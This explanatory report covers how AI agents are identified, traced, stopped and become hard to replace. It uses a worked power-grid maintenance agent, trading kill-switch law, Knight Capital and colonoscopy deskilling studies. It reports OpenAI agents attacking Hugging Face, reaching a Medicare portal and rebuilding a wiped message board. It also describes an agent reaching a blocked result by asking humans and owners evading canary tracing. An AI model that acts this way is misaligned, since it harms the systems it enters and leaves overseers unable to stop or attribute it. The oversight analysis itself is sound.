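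Exact permissions can also fail, because individually authorised steps may add up to a result that nobody approved, as Kurtz and Krawiecka warn. The agent might open line 14 and then line 15, both on the list, and black out a village that needs at least one of them. The gateways would have found a valid credential each time, so the credential would not have prevented the blackout, though it would help establish who was responsible.

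### Handing part of the task to a second agent

Suppose the maintenance agent needs two repair crews for line 14 and asks a contractor's booking agent to find them. The maintenance agent should not pass on its own credential, since the contractor's agent could then switch lines. It should also not use an engineer's password, because the logs would record its actions as hers.

Instance 4471 instead issues a second credential with a narrower scope and signs it with its own key. The credential names the contractor's agent as the holder, allows it to book two crews for line 14 for up to 6,000 dollars, expires at noon, and forbids the agent from passing it on. It also contains a fingerprint of the first credential.

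The contractor's agent presents both credentials to the network company's scheduling system. The system checks that instance 4471 signed the second credential and that the company signed the first. It then checks that the first lets its holder pass on permission to book crews, that the second grants nothing the first did not, and that neither has expired or is on the cancellation list. If every check passes, the system accepts the booking. If the contractor's agent then asks a substation to open line 14 early so that the crew can start, the gateway refuses and logs the attempt.

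Suppose the crews arrive at line 41. The credentials lead from the booking to the contractor's agent, then to instance 4471, and then to the head of automated switching. They do not show whether instance 4471 asked for the wrong line or the contractor's agent misread the request, so somebody has to read the messages between the two agents to find out.

The chain also breaks if one participant ignores it. If the contractor's agent emails the job to a freelancer's agent and lends it the credential, the scheduling system's log will record the wrong agent. This may be a common weakness, since Kurtz and Krawiecka report that systems rarely use cryptography to verify trust between agents.

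### Logs of the whole chain

Credentials establish what an agent was allowed to do, but investigators need logs to learn what it did. The logs they need cover the instructions it received, the tools it used and their settings, the results, and any human approvals. Chan and colleagues write that recording explicit approvals makes it easier to assess responsibility. The record can also protect the approver if it shows how little time she had to review each plan.

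A log is useful evidence only if nobody can change it without being detected. In one common method, each entry includes a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the entry before it. Anyone who changes an old entry would then have to change every later one too, and the latest hash would no longer match a copy kept elsewhere.

The larger problem is that no single organisation has the whole record. The developer's log records the model's inputs and outputs, but not whether a switch moved. The substation's log records that the switch moved, but not why, and the contractor has a third log. Investigators can easily join the three if every entry includes the number of the credential used. Otherwise, they have to match entries by time and guesswork.

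### Standards in late 2026

Several companies already sell or use parts of such a system. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests so that a website can confirm they came from the agent. Google Cloud ties an agent's credentials to the computing environment where it runs, so that a thief cannot use them elsewhere.

Public bodies have started more recently. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents in 2026. Its cybersecurity centre began a project on how agents should identify themselves and prove their authority. Kurtz and Krawiecka took the project as a sign that authoritative American standards were coming. A Chinese national committee is drafting standards for agent identity codes and their management, and China's internet regulator has called for a central registry of agents.

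There is also some international agreement about the aims. Researchers, companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026, and a statement with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries followed in July. Its ten principles for managing agents include traceable identity and auditability, but it leaves chains of agents from several suppliers for further research. In August, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other controls depend on. The network company could therefore build the credential described above for its own substations, but it could not assume that a contractor's agent could read it.

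### Thin and thick identity

*How to Count AIs* distinguishes two kinds of identity for AI systems. A "thin" identity ties an agent's action to a human principal, while a "thick" identity picks out the agent itself as one lasting unit with a coherent set of goals. The credential for instance 4471 provides thin identity, which is what people who have lost power need in order to know which company to approach.

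Even thin identity is hard to secure, because people who could be liable for their agents' actions have a reason to prefer agents that are difficult to trace. They can also hide easily, since starting another copy of a model takes far less effort than stealing a person's identity or setting up a shell company.

The case for thick identity begins with the limits of holding owners liable. An owner may be abroad, bankrupt or dead, and even a careful owner cannot foresee or watch every decision an agent makes. *How to Count AIs* compares the agent to a shop employee who kills someone. The law may hold the employer liable too, but it would be strange if it could never punish the employee. The article argues that agents pursue goals and adapt to disincentives, so penalties could influence them directly, whether or not they are conscious. That only works if the penalties fall on the right agent.

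Identical twins illustrate what "the right agent" means. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever Betty does wrong. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law must treat the twins separately. But if both are satisfied as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did, and only punishing both will deter them. Whether the law should count the twins as one agent or two therefore depends on how their goals are related. Courts occasionally face a version of this problem. In a Brazilian paternity case the article cites, a DNA test could not distinguish between two identical twins and neither would admit to being the father, so the court ordered both to pay child support.

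Software agents are routinely copied and deleted, which can make it hard to tell which agent is responsible for an action. An agent that maintains a power grid might start forty copies of itself during a storm, one for each district, and only one might still be running by morning. If one of the deleted copies caused a blackout, it is unclear whether the surviving copy is fully, partly or not at all responsible. The answer may depend on whether the copies shared only the model's weights or also its instructions and memory. The question is harder if the developer then updates the model, or if some of the instances ran on another company's model. Numbering each instance allows investigators to tell the copies apart, but neither the numbers nor the model's weights would establish whether the copies acted as one agent.

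*How to Count AIs* proposes to avoid this question with a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation", which AIs would run and identifiable people would own. It could hold property and defend lawsuits, and the law would recognise its actions only if they carried its digital certificate. Because the AIs in charge would need the company's money and computing power for their goals, they would have reason to share the certificate only with AIs that wanted the same things. Companies that shared it carelessly would lose their assets and disappear, so over time each surviving company would behave like a single agent with one set of goals.

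The public record of owners would help with thin identity immediately. The rest of the proposal is more speculative because it assumes that AIs would respond to financial losses roughly as firms do, and that competition would remove badly run companies before they do much harm. For now, thin identity seems sufficient for systems like the maintenance agent, whose owner is known, solvent and regulated.

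### Finding the owner of an agent without a credential

When an agent carries no credential, investigators have to work backwards from its actions. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is difficult even if all the evidence exists. The victim can see what the agent did, but not the account behind it. The vendor, the company that hosts the model, has logs that link every use of the model to an account, but it cannot tell which of its many simultaneous sessions caused the damage. Investigators can connect the two sides through legal requests and payment records, but only case by case, and Chocron and colleagues expect agents to cause incidents faster than investigators can trace them.

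Their solution is to have the agent carry a searchable marker, or "canary", into the vendor's logs. It works in four steps:

1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. That body places a marker in something the agent is going to read, for example a reply to one of its messages.
2. The body notes when the agent read the marker and sends the marker and a short time window to each participating vendor.
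3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window. The agent normally passes what it reads on to its model, so the marker should turn up in one of them.
4. The vendor identifies the account. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or release the details under legal process.

Because the vendor does the searching, the authorised body does not see the conversations of unrelated customers.

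The simplest marker is an invented reference code. When the agent's owner did nothing to avoid detection, the search found every code inserted into conversations. But ordinary processing can destroy a code, for instance when speech software mishears it, so Chocron and colleagues also tested markers based on meaning, such as the topic, tone or layout of what the agent reads. Any one of these properties is too common to identify a session (many callers are angry at any given moment, for example), so the authorised body picks a secret combination. In the conversation tests, it picked five properties from a list of thirty, which allows 142,506 combinations, and counted a session as a match if the detector found at least three of the five. The tests with web pages and with hacking exercises required four out of five.

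| What the agent was doing | Marked cases found | Unmarked cases wrongly matched | Marked cases found when the owner tried hard to evade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 96.9% | 10.6% | 93.9% |
| Holding conversations | 96.4% | 1.5% | 19.2% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 3.6% | 71.4% |

Even a false-match rate of 1.5 per cent would produce about 150 false matches along with the real one if 10,000 conversations were in progress during the time window. A stricter setting in the same tests, which required at least six of nine properties to appear, reduced the rate to 0.2 per cent, or about 20 false matches, but found only 79 per cent of the marked conversations. The search therefore produces a ranked list for people to review. If a vendor automatically suspended every account on the list, most of the customers affected would be innocent.

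The last column shows that an uncooperative owner can weaken the method and, in conversations, nearly defeat it at that setting. In hacking exercises with slightly larger sets of markers, evasion also cut the share of tasks the agent solved from 39 to 17 per cent in one case and from 31 to 9 per cent in another. These runs used different settings from those in the table, so the evasion that caused the drops shown there may have reduced performance by a different amount.

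The published rates may somewhat overstate the detector's accuracy. Another language model generated the conversations, and the false-match rate for hacking rests on only 150 sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the detector more data. To trace an agent, the authorised body must also reach it while it is still active, or guess where it will go next, and the vendor must keep logs, cooperate and be honest.

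### Two incidents at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face, which led to a shutdown bill in the US Congress, shows how attribution worked without a system for tracing agents to the people who control them. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 covers the incident. The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. On July 20, OpenAI found that its agents had probably been responsible.

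According to Chocron and colleagues, Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack on its own and begun to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its evaluations. It became clear that the agents were OpenAI's only when the two investigations connected. The attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to step in.

Identifying a probable culprit a week after an attack ends is fast for cybercrime. But the circumstances were unusually favourable, because a single company had trained the model, was running the agents and held the logs. A credential would probably not have helped, since an intruder does not need to show one. A marker search might have helped, but only if OpenAI had searched its own internal tests as well as its customers' accounts. OpenAI would then have been investigating itself, and the protocol relies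 on the vendor being honest. Giving an outside party access to the logs would be a sensible safeguard in such cases.

Attribution took much longer in Australia. On June 18, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks after it happened. A search that starts with a victim's complaint cannot begin until the victim notices something. When an agent does no visible damage, the developer may be the only party able to notice, so everyone else depends on how closely it watches its agents and how soon it reports what it finds.

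### What tracing cannot do

The marker protocol does not cover agents whose owners run the model on their own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, then use and modify it without the original developer's oversight (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*), so no vendor has logs for investigators to search. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so criminals who choose them to avoid being traced do not lose much capability. Investigators may still find such an owner through payments or the company that rents out the computers, but the protocol was meant to replace that slow work.

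Stolen credentials lead investigators to the wrong person. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe API keys, the fixed codes software uses to log in to a service, as a main target for state-backed hackers because they often give broad, long-lasting access. If a thief uses the maintenance agent's key, every signature will be valid and every log will point to the network company. Credentials that expire within hours give the thief less time. The company may still have to prove that it did not control its own agent, which is difficult if the only evidence is a log of valid signatures.

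Tracing also reduces privacy, including for people who have done nothing wrong. Chan and colleagues note that reduced anonymity can endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. For example, an employee who uses an agent to send a journalist documents about a safety fault has good reason to stay anonymous. Identifiers can also help attackers, who could use leaked activity records to choose valuable targets and find websites where they could plant instructions for a particular agent to read. Requiring identification only for consequential actions, such as switching power lines or moving large sums of money, would avoid much of this harm but leave many agents untraceable.

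Finally, knowing who owns an agent does not guarantee that anyone can stop the agent. Suppose the neighbouring network company learns within an hour that the agent flooding its booking system belongs to a small firm abroad. The firm may not answer the phone, or its only engineer may not know how to halt the agent safely halfway through a job. Whoever issued the agent's credential could revoke it, and every system that checks credentials would then deny the agent access. The agent would keep running and could still use any system that does not check them.

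## What does it take to stop an AI system that is in use?

An engineer in an electricity company's control room sees a maintenance agent disconnecting a power line that it should have left alone. The agent's credential identifies it as instance 4471, so she knows whose agent it is, and nobody disputes her right to stop it. She still has to decide what to stop, because the fault may be in this one run or in the model.

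### Levels of stopping

There are at least seven ways to stop the agent. The table lists them from narrowest to widest, with rough estimates of how long each takes if somebody has prepared it.

| Level | Who can do it | How fast | What keeps running | Who else loses something |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the session | The engineer | Seconds | Other sessions, jobs the agent has already scheduled, and agents it has hired | Nobody |
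| Revoke the credentials | The network company | Seconds if every gateway checks the cancellation list each time, otherwise until the credentials expire | The agent, which can still plan and can use any system that does not check | Agents whose own credentials depend on the cancelled one |
| Disable one capability, such as switching | The network company or the integrator | Minutes if the product has a setting for it, days if somebody must write one | All the agent's other work | Staff who rely on that capability |
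| Return to an earlier version | The integrator for its product, the developer for its model | Minutes to hours | The agent, with the earlier version's faults | Other customers, if the developer withdraws the new version from everyone |
| Stop serving the model | The developer or the cloud host | Minutes | Stored weights, copies elsewhere, and jobs in the company's own systems | Every customer of that model |
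| Stop the computers | The owner of the data centre | Minutes for one site, longer for many | Copies at other sites | Everyone else who uses those computers |
| Delete the weights | Whoever holds each copy | Minutes for one copy | Every copy in other hands, including forgotten backups | Every user, permanently, if it was the last copy |

Ending the agent's session may not stop the harm. The agent may have put an entry in the company's scheduling system the previous afternoon that opens line 15 at half past two, and that entry will run whether or not the agent does. The contractor's booking agent will also carry on with the job it received. To stop everything the agent set in motion, the company has to find every timer, message and helper agent linked to the agent's credential. Cancelling the credential blocks the line 15 entry only if the scheduling system checks credentials again when it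 carries out an entry.

Disabling a single capability does the least damage to the company's other work, but the agent may reach the same result by another route. If it can no longer send switching instructions but can still email repair crews, it might ask a crew to open the switch by hand. Asking a person is a normal way to finish a job when a tool fails, so the agent need not be trying to evade anyone. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026, when its agents replaced the message board that the company had wiped.

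Restoring a version that worked last week may not be safe, because the data, settings and connected software may have changed since then. That version may also be unavailable if the developer has retired the model it uses.

Broader shutdowns can stop more than necessary, as in the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The AI Kill Switch Act provides for graduated measures, but these only help someone who knows roughly what is wrong, and in the first few minutes the engineer probably does not. A sensible default would be to cut the agent's access to any equipment that can hurt people, keep the logs, and investigate afterward, although cutting access at the wrong moment can also cause harm.

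### Why "off" is not always safe

Machine builders have rules for stopping machines in use. Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the three kinds of stop in EN 60204-1, the European edition of the IEC 60204-1 standard for the electrical equipment of machines. A category 0 stop immediately cuts power to the motors and other parts that move the machine. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until those parts have brought the machine to a halt, and then cuts it. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt, but leaves the power on. On a large circular saw, for example, a category 0 stop lets the blade coast unless there is a separate brake, whereas a category 1 stop can use the motor to slow it down.

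Only categories 0 and 1 are suitable in an emergency. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from a sensor manufacturer, category 2 is only for changes of operating mode and may not be used when there is danger. A separate standard, ISO 13850, covers emergency stops. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, which summarises the 2006 edition, describes a stop triggered by a single human action. It must be available at all times and override all other functions, without impairing devices for freeing trapped people. The designer chooses between categories 0 and 1 by assessing the risks. The current edition, from ISO (2015), exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

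The categories concern power to the machine's moving parts, and its controller may stay on. For the maintenance agent, the moving parts are the substation switches, which its credential lets it operate. Revoking that credential at once is therefore closest to a category 0 stop, even though the model keeps running.

Now imagine that the agent is moving a village from line 14, which needs repair, to line 15. In this part of the network the two lines must not supply the village at the same time, so the agent works in this order:

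1. It checks that line 15 can carry the village's load.
2. It opens the switch between the village and line 14.
3. It closes the switch between the village and line 15.
4. It earths line 14, which means connecting it to the ground so that the crew can touch it safely.
5. It tells the crew to begin.

The village normally loses power for a second or two between steps 2 and 3. If the engineer revokes the credential in that gap, the switches stay where they are and the village stays dark. If she revokes it between steps 3 and 4, the village has power, but a crew is waiting beside a line that nobody has earthed. Stopping the agent after step 5 does no immediate harm. But if the agent had the only list of the crews at work, the next person to restore power to line 14 could kill someone.

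A category 1 stop would first restore the village's supply from whichever line is sound, then remove the agent's access. In a category 2 stop, the agent would be told to pause but could still switch lines, which gives no protection if it is ignoring instructions.

The weakness of a category 1 stop is that it relies on something to carry out the controlled part. If the agent is faulty or an attacker has taken it over, it should not get another minute to finish its work. The company could instead put a short, fixed program in the substation gateways. On a stop signal, the program would connect the village to a working line and then refuse all instructions from the agent. The stop should also have a time limit, so that the agent loses access even if the program fails. Somebody has to work out the safe state for every step of every sequence beforehand, since the engineer can't do it in two seconds.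 This is more work than fitting a stop button to a saw, because a saw is usually safe once it stands still, while a power network has to keep running to be safe.

### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its automated systems malfunctioned, and Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460 million. The system was conventional software, but people could easily have the same difficulties stopping an AI agent.

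*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the trouble to old code in Knight's order router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had once counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

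In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to start. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked his work. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked. From 212 customer orders, the router produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

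From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of 2 million dollars, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where each had come from.

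The technology team looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Flagged orders were still coming in, so those servers began running Power Peg too. The team had restored an earlier version of the software, but the flag's meaning had changed since Knight last used that version.

Knight eventually stopped the orders, so it must have had a way to do so. But it lacked a procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and, as the SEC put it, "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. The delay cost an average of about 10 million dollars a minute over the 45 minutes. The staff's choice is understandable, since disconnecting would have interrupted service to customers and a repair might have been moments away. That is a good reason to set the conditions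 for disconnecting before an emergency, when nobody is hoping for a quick repair.

Halting the router did not make Knight safe either. Knight was left with unintended trades, having bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. The loss came from these positions.

Knight also had automatic stops in one of its trading groups, where strategies shut down when they lost too much. In October 2011 the firm lost nearly 7.5 million dollars when a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market. It fixed that one system but did not ask whether others could send bad orders too. In 2013 Knight agreed to pay 12 million dollars to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

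### Kill functions in trading

That rule, 15c3-5, had applied for about a year when Knight's router failed. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) is meant to prevent bad orders. A broker's controls must reject orders that would take the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like errors because of their price, size or similarity to earlier ones. The broker must keep its financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control" and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them. The rule doesn't mention a kill switch, but the SEC relied on its general duty to manage risk when it faulted Knight for having no guidance on disconnecting. In 2015, *Regulatory Notice 15-09* from FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, suggested but did not require a way to disable an algorithm quickly "with a minimal number of steps".

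European law is more explicit. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all trading venues. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, it could not cancel only one algorithm's orders. AI agents raise the same problem of attribution, but a trading firm only has to solve it for its own orders.

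ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, allows a trading firm to combine several switches and procedures instead of relying on one button, provided that a single decision can immediately withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. CQG's *Emergency Controls* describes one trading platform's version, a web page where the user can cancel orders by customer, trader, contract or algorithm, among other criteria, after confirming the request.

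In other articles of the regulation, the European Commission requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the event that triggers them. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must disable itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm must have a policy for using the kill function and a plan for managing the orders and positions that remain, and it must be able to shut an algorithm down without causing disorderly trading. Every year it must test whether its controls can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

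Some of these duties would probably have helped Knight more than the kill function, because cancelling unexecuted orders does not undo completed trades or prevent an algorithm from sending new orders. An automatic limit on repetition might have stopped Power Peg before anyone noticed it. Article 18 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires trading venues, such as exchanges, to have their own kill function, which they can use to delete a member's orders when the member is technically unable to do so.

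The network company could copy most of this. Its gateways could block the agent after, say, ten switching instructions in a minute, and the control room could have one procedure that cancels everything an agent has pending. The gateways could also serve as the second switch, working even when the company's main systems do not. The comparison is weaker for the rest of the agent's work. An exchange can delete an unexecuted order because it has a number and sits in a queue, but an email to a repair crew can't be cancelled once someone has acted on it.

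Financial regulators have so far said little specific to AI agents. ESMA's February briefing (2026) addresses differences in how national authorities supervise algorithmic trading and only touches on AI. FINRA notes in its 2026 report that autonomous agents may require new kinds of oversight, such as tracking their actions and restricting their access to systems, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025).

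### Systems without a single switch

A widely used hosted model runs on many computers. Its developer may spread them across several data centres, with software that sends customers' requests to another site when one fails. This keeps the service available when a site loses power, whether by accident or because someone cut it deliberately. The most practical place to stop such a model is the shared software that checks customers' accounts and distributes their requests. The developer usually controls this software, so an authority that shut one data centre without the developer's help might achieve very little.

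Agents can also spread to other computers. If an agent copies only its program and instructions, each copy still has to call the developer's model, and the developer can stop them all by blocking the accounts they use. If the agent also copies the model's weights, the copies can run without the developer, and somebody has to find and stop each one.

Open-weight models start out in this position. Their developer can close its own service and remove the download page, but existing copies will keep working. If the network company ran its agent on an open-weight model in its own building, it could carry out all seven kinds of stop on its own copy, but no one could do so for every copy. The company benefits because no developer can take its model away, but the lack of a way to stop every copy is a serious problem if the model turns out to be dangerous.

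Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that it becomes very hard to stop people using a powerful model once its weights reach the public or malicious actors. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation concerned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Developers might one day build models that run only on particular hardware, or that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses, but in the paper's assessment neither method had a working prototype in 2025. The more reliable options are to keep the weights secure, not to release them, or not to train the model.

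### What governments would need for a wider halt

Barnett and colleagues ask what governments would need to halt dangerous AI activities together. They distinguish restrictions on training models, adapting them after training, and running them (inference). Only restrictions on inference directly stop a system already in use. A ban on making new AI chips, one of the plans they discuss, could delay more powerful models for years but would leave every existing agent running.

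They list 35 technical measures and grade how ready each one is. "High" means there is no technological obstacle, "medium" means the measure needs significant work, and "low" means there is not even a working prototype. They grade 15 measures high, 12 medium and 8 low, and call these grades preliminary. The measures below matter most for stopping a system that is already running.

| Measure | Readiness in 2025 | Use in a shutdown |
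|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High | Shows where the computers are |
| Chips that report their own location | Low | Finds computers that somebody has moved or hidden |
| Inspecting and monitoring data centres | High | Confirms that the computers are off |
| Controls at the data centre, such as kill switches for chips | High | Stops the computers |
| Chips with built-in limits on what they run | Low | Stops dangerous work without stopping the rest |
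| Software that monitors or restricts AI tasks | Low | Does the same, but is easier to get round |
| Monitoring or restricting personal computers | Low | Reaches copies outside data centres |
| Security for model weights | Medium | Limits the number of copies |

A measure can be graded "high" even if no government has it in place. Data-centre owners can already switch off their own computers, and the EU AI Act uses a threshold of computing power to identify models that may pose systemic risks. But Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025 that international tracking of AI chips still had to begin, and that most plans for a halt depended on measures with low readiness. The grades also suggest that shutting down a whole data centre would be easier than stopping one kind of work inside it. Governments that relied on the most ready measures would therefore cut off many harmless users along with the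 dangerous system.

Building these powers also raises political objections. The full list includes espionage and tracking the movements of important researchers, and Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the measures would greatly expand international governmental authority over AI development. They argue that waiting until dangerous systems are in use would require much more invasive measures, which might not work. That seems right for models whose weights have spread, but it doesn't establish how likely such an emergency is or how much intrusion would be justified to prepare for it.

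In an emergency, authorities would first have to find the computers running the system, for example through their internet addresses. If the system runs only in data centres, Barnett and colleagues think shutting it down would be relatively straightforward. If it has spread to personal computers, finding all the copies could be effectively impossible. For that case, they suggest research into last resorts such as cyber weapons, electromagnetic pulses that disable electronics over a wide area, and shutting down parts of the electrical grid, without claiming that any of these would work. A deliberate blackout would also leave every hospital, water pump and telephone mast in the area without electricity once backup power ran out, and a copy on a computer in the next region would keep running.

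## Why does dependence on an AI system make it costly to shut down?

An electricity company's maintenance agent may be much harder to stop in its fourth year than in its first week, even if the stop button works just as well. By then the agent plans every outage, the planners it replaced have left, and repair contractors have arranged their work around its schedules. If the company stops the agent, it has to find another way to plan outages and coordinate contractors while the lines keep wearing out.

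Besides dependence, any one of several things can be enough to make an AI system hard to shut down. The system may gain influence faster than people can react, or so quietly that they see no reason to. Backups may keep it running after somebody cuts the power at one site, and it may copy itself or spread into new areas. It may defend itself, or have people defend it, with anything from hacking to lawyers and public relations. Some of these would require capabilities well beyond those of a maintenance agent, but dependence requires only that the system is useful and that people get used to it. Large banks have similarly become "too big to fail" without anyone designing them to resist closure.

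### Switching costs and lock-in

A customer who changes supplier usually has to pay for more than the new product, and economists call the extra expense a switching cost. At the network company, the integrator wrote its instructions for one model, the engineers tested that model on hundreds of fault codes, and the control-room staff learned which of its recommendations to distrust. The company would have to repeat most of this work with another model, even a cheaper and more accurate one. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, conclude that switching costs hinder customers from moving to a more efficient supplier and give the existing supplier market power over them. The same costs arise when a customer wants to leave because the product has turned out to be dangerous.

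Lock-in can also happen to a whole industry. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two maintenance agents, A and B, compete for network companies. Companies with overhead lines value A at 10 and B at 8, while companies with underground cables value A at 8 and B at 10. Each existing customer adds 0.1 to an agent's value, because the agent's maker has seen more faults and more contractors have connected to the agent. The companies choose one after another, in random order.

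At first, each company chooses the agent it prefers. But if chance gives A a lead of more than 20 customers, A becomes worth more than B even to a company with underground cables. Every company then chooses A, and B can't catch up. Arthur concludes that the winning technology is not necessarily efficient and that standard taxes or subsidies cannot easily change the result. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauge, which is worth more to a railway when more connecting railways use it. If regulators later found a dangerous fault in agent A, B's maker might already have gone out of business.

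### What grows up around the system

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, describes how people and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology as its use spreads. Before the network company had the agent, its planners met every Monday with a scheduling program and a phone list of repair crews. They might keep this up for the agent's first few months. After a year the company cancels its licence for the scheduling program, and after two years half the numbers on the phone list are wrong. Managers approve each adjustment because it saves a little money, but each one makes going back take longer, so the agent becomes hard to replace without anyone deciding that it should.

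Other systems also come to rely on the agent. The warehouse's ordering program might read the agent's schedule every night to decide which transformers to buy, and a customer-service program might use the same schedule to warn households about outages. The people who set up these connections may never have told the control room about them. If the company stops the agent, the warehouse orders no transformers and the households get no warning.

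The programs may also share a model. Sienicki and Sienicki note that when essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure, their failures may become correlated. Withdrawing a shared model could have the same effect. If the network company, its warehouse and its main contractor all relied on a model that the developer retired, none of them could help the others.

A substitute may also need fresh approval. A regulator that has approved the maintenance agent has four years of evidence about how it behaves, and none about its replacement. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that nobody can fully calculate in advance the risks of complex systems with rare but severe failures, such as electricity grids and nuclear plants. Engineers therefore learn from operating experience, and a significant innovation makes part of that experience obsolete. In an emergency, the regulator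 could waive the usual tests to replace an agent with a known fault, but nobody would then know what faults the replacement has.

Replacing an AI system takes longer if few companies can supply the substitute. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) describes a field in which a few frontier models and datasets dominate. If only three developers sold a model good enough to run a power network, and one had to withdraw its model, perhaps a hundred network companies would approach the other two in the same week. A company that had planned to switch in five days might spend most of that time waiting for one of them to respond.

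### Do people lose the skills that an AI system replaces?

Manual planning would be a good fallback if the company still had people who could do it, but some will have retired and others will be out of practice. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that this loss of expertise can begin before the AI takes over, an effect it calls anticipatory disinvestment. A company that expects to automate planning in three years has little reason to train planners now, and a young engineer has little reason to learn the job. The resulting shortage of planners increases the need to automate.

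The best-known measurements of skill loss come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera. AI programs can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. Doctors look especially for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

In 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI program. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review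 of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors' skills decline after they use AI.

The Polish study found lower detection after AI arrived, even after adjusting for several factors, but it could not adjust for everything. Examinations were not assigned at random to the periods before and after, so, as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the patients may have differed, or detection may have changed with the season or over time for some other reason. If AI did cause the drop, the result is alarming, because the doctors were experienced and only three months had passed.

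A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss. It followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. It tested withdrawal more directly than the Polish comparison because it took the program away. It measured how often doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which is a rougher indicator than how often they found adenomas.

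| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did better with AI. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point when the analysis adjusted for differences between patients. But the trial was small, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the 95 per cent confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one. The two studies therefore do not show whether a few months with AI make doctors worse at finding growths without it.

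Neither study provides much evidence about the planners. The doctors were still handling the camera and looking at the screen while they used AI, so they kept practising most of the task. A planner whose job the agent has taken over may not have planned an outage for four years. She is more like the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who had little practice at flying by hand when the autopilot disconnected. She would very likely have lost some skill, but how much, and how fast she could relearn it, would depend on the job.

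### People who want the system to stay

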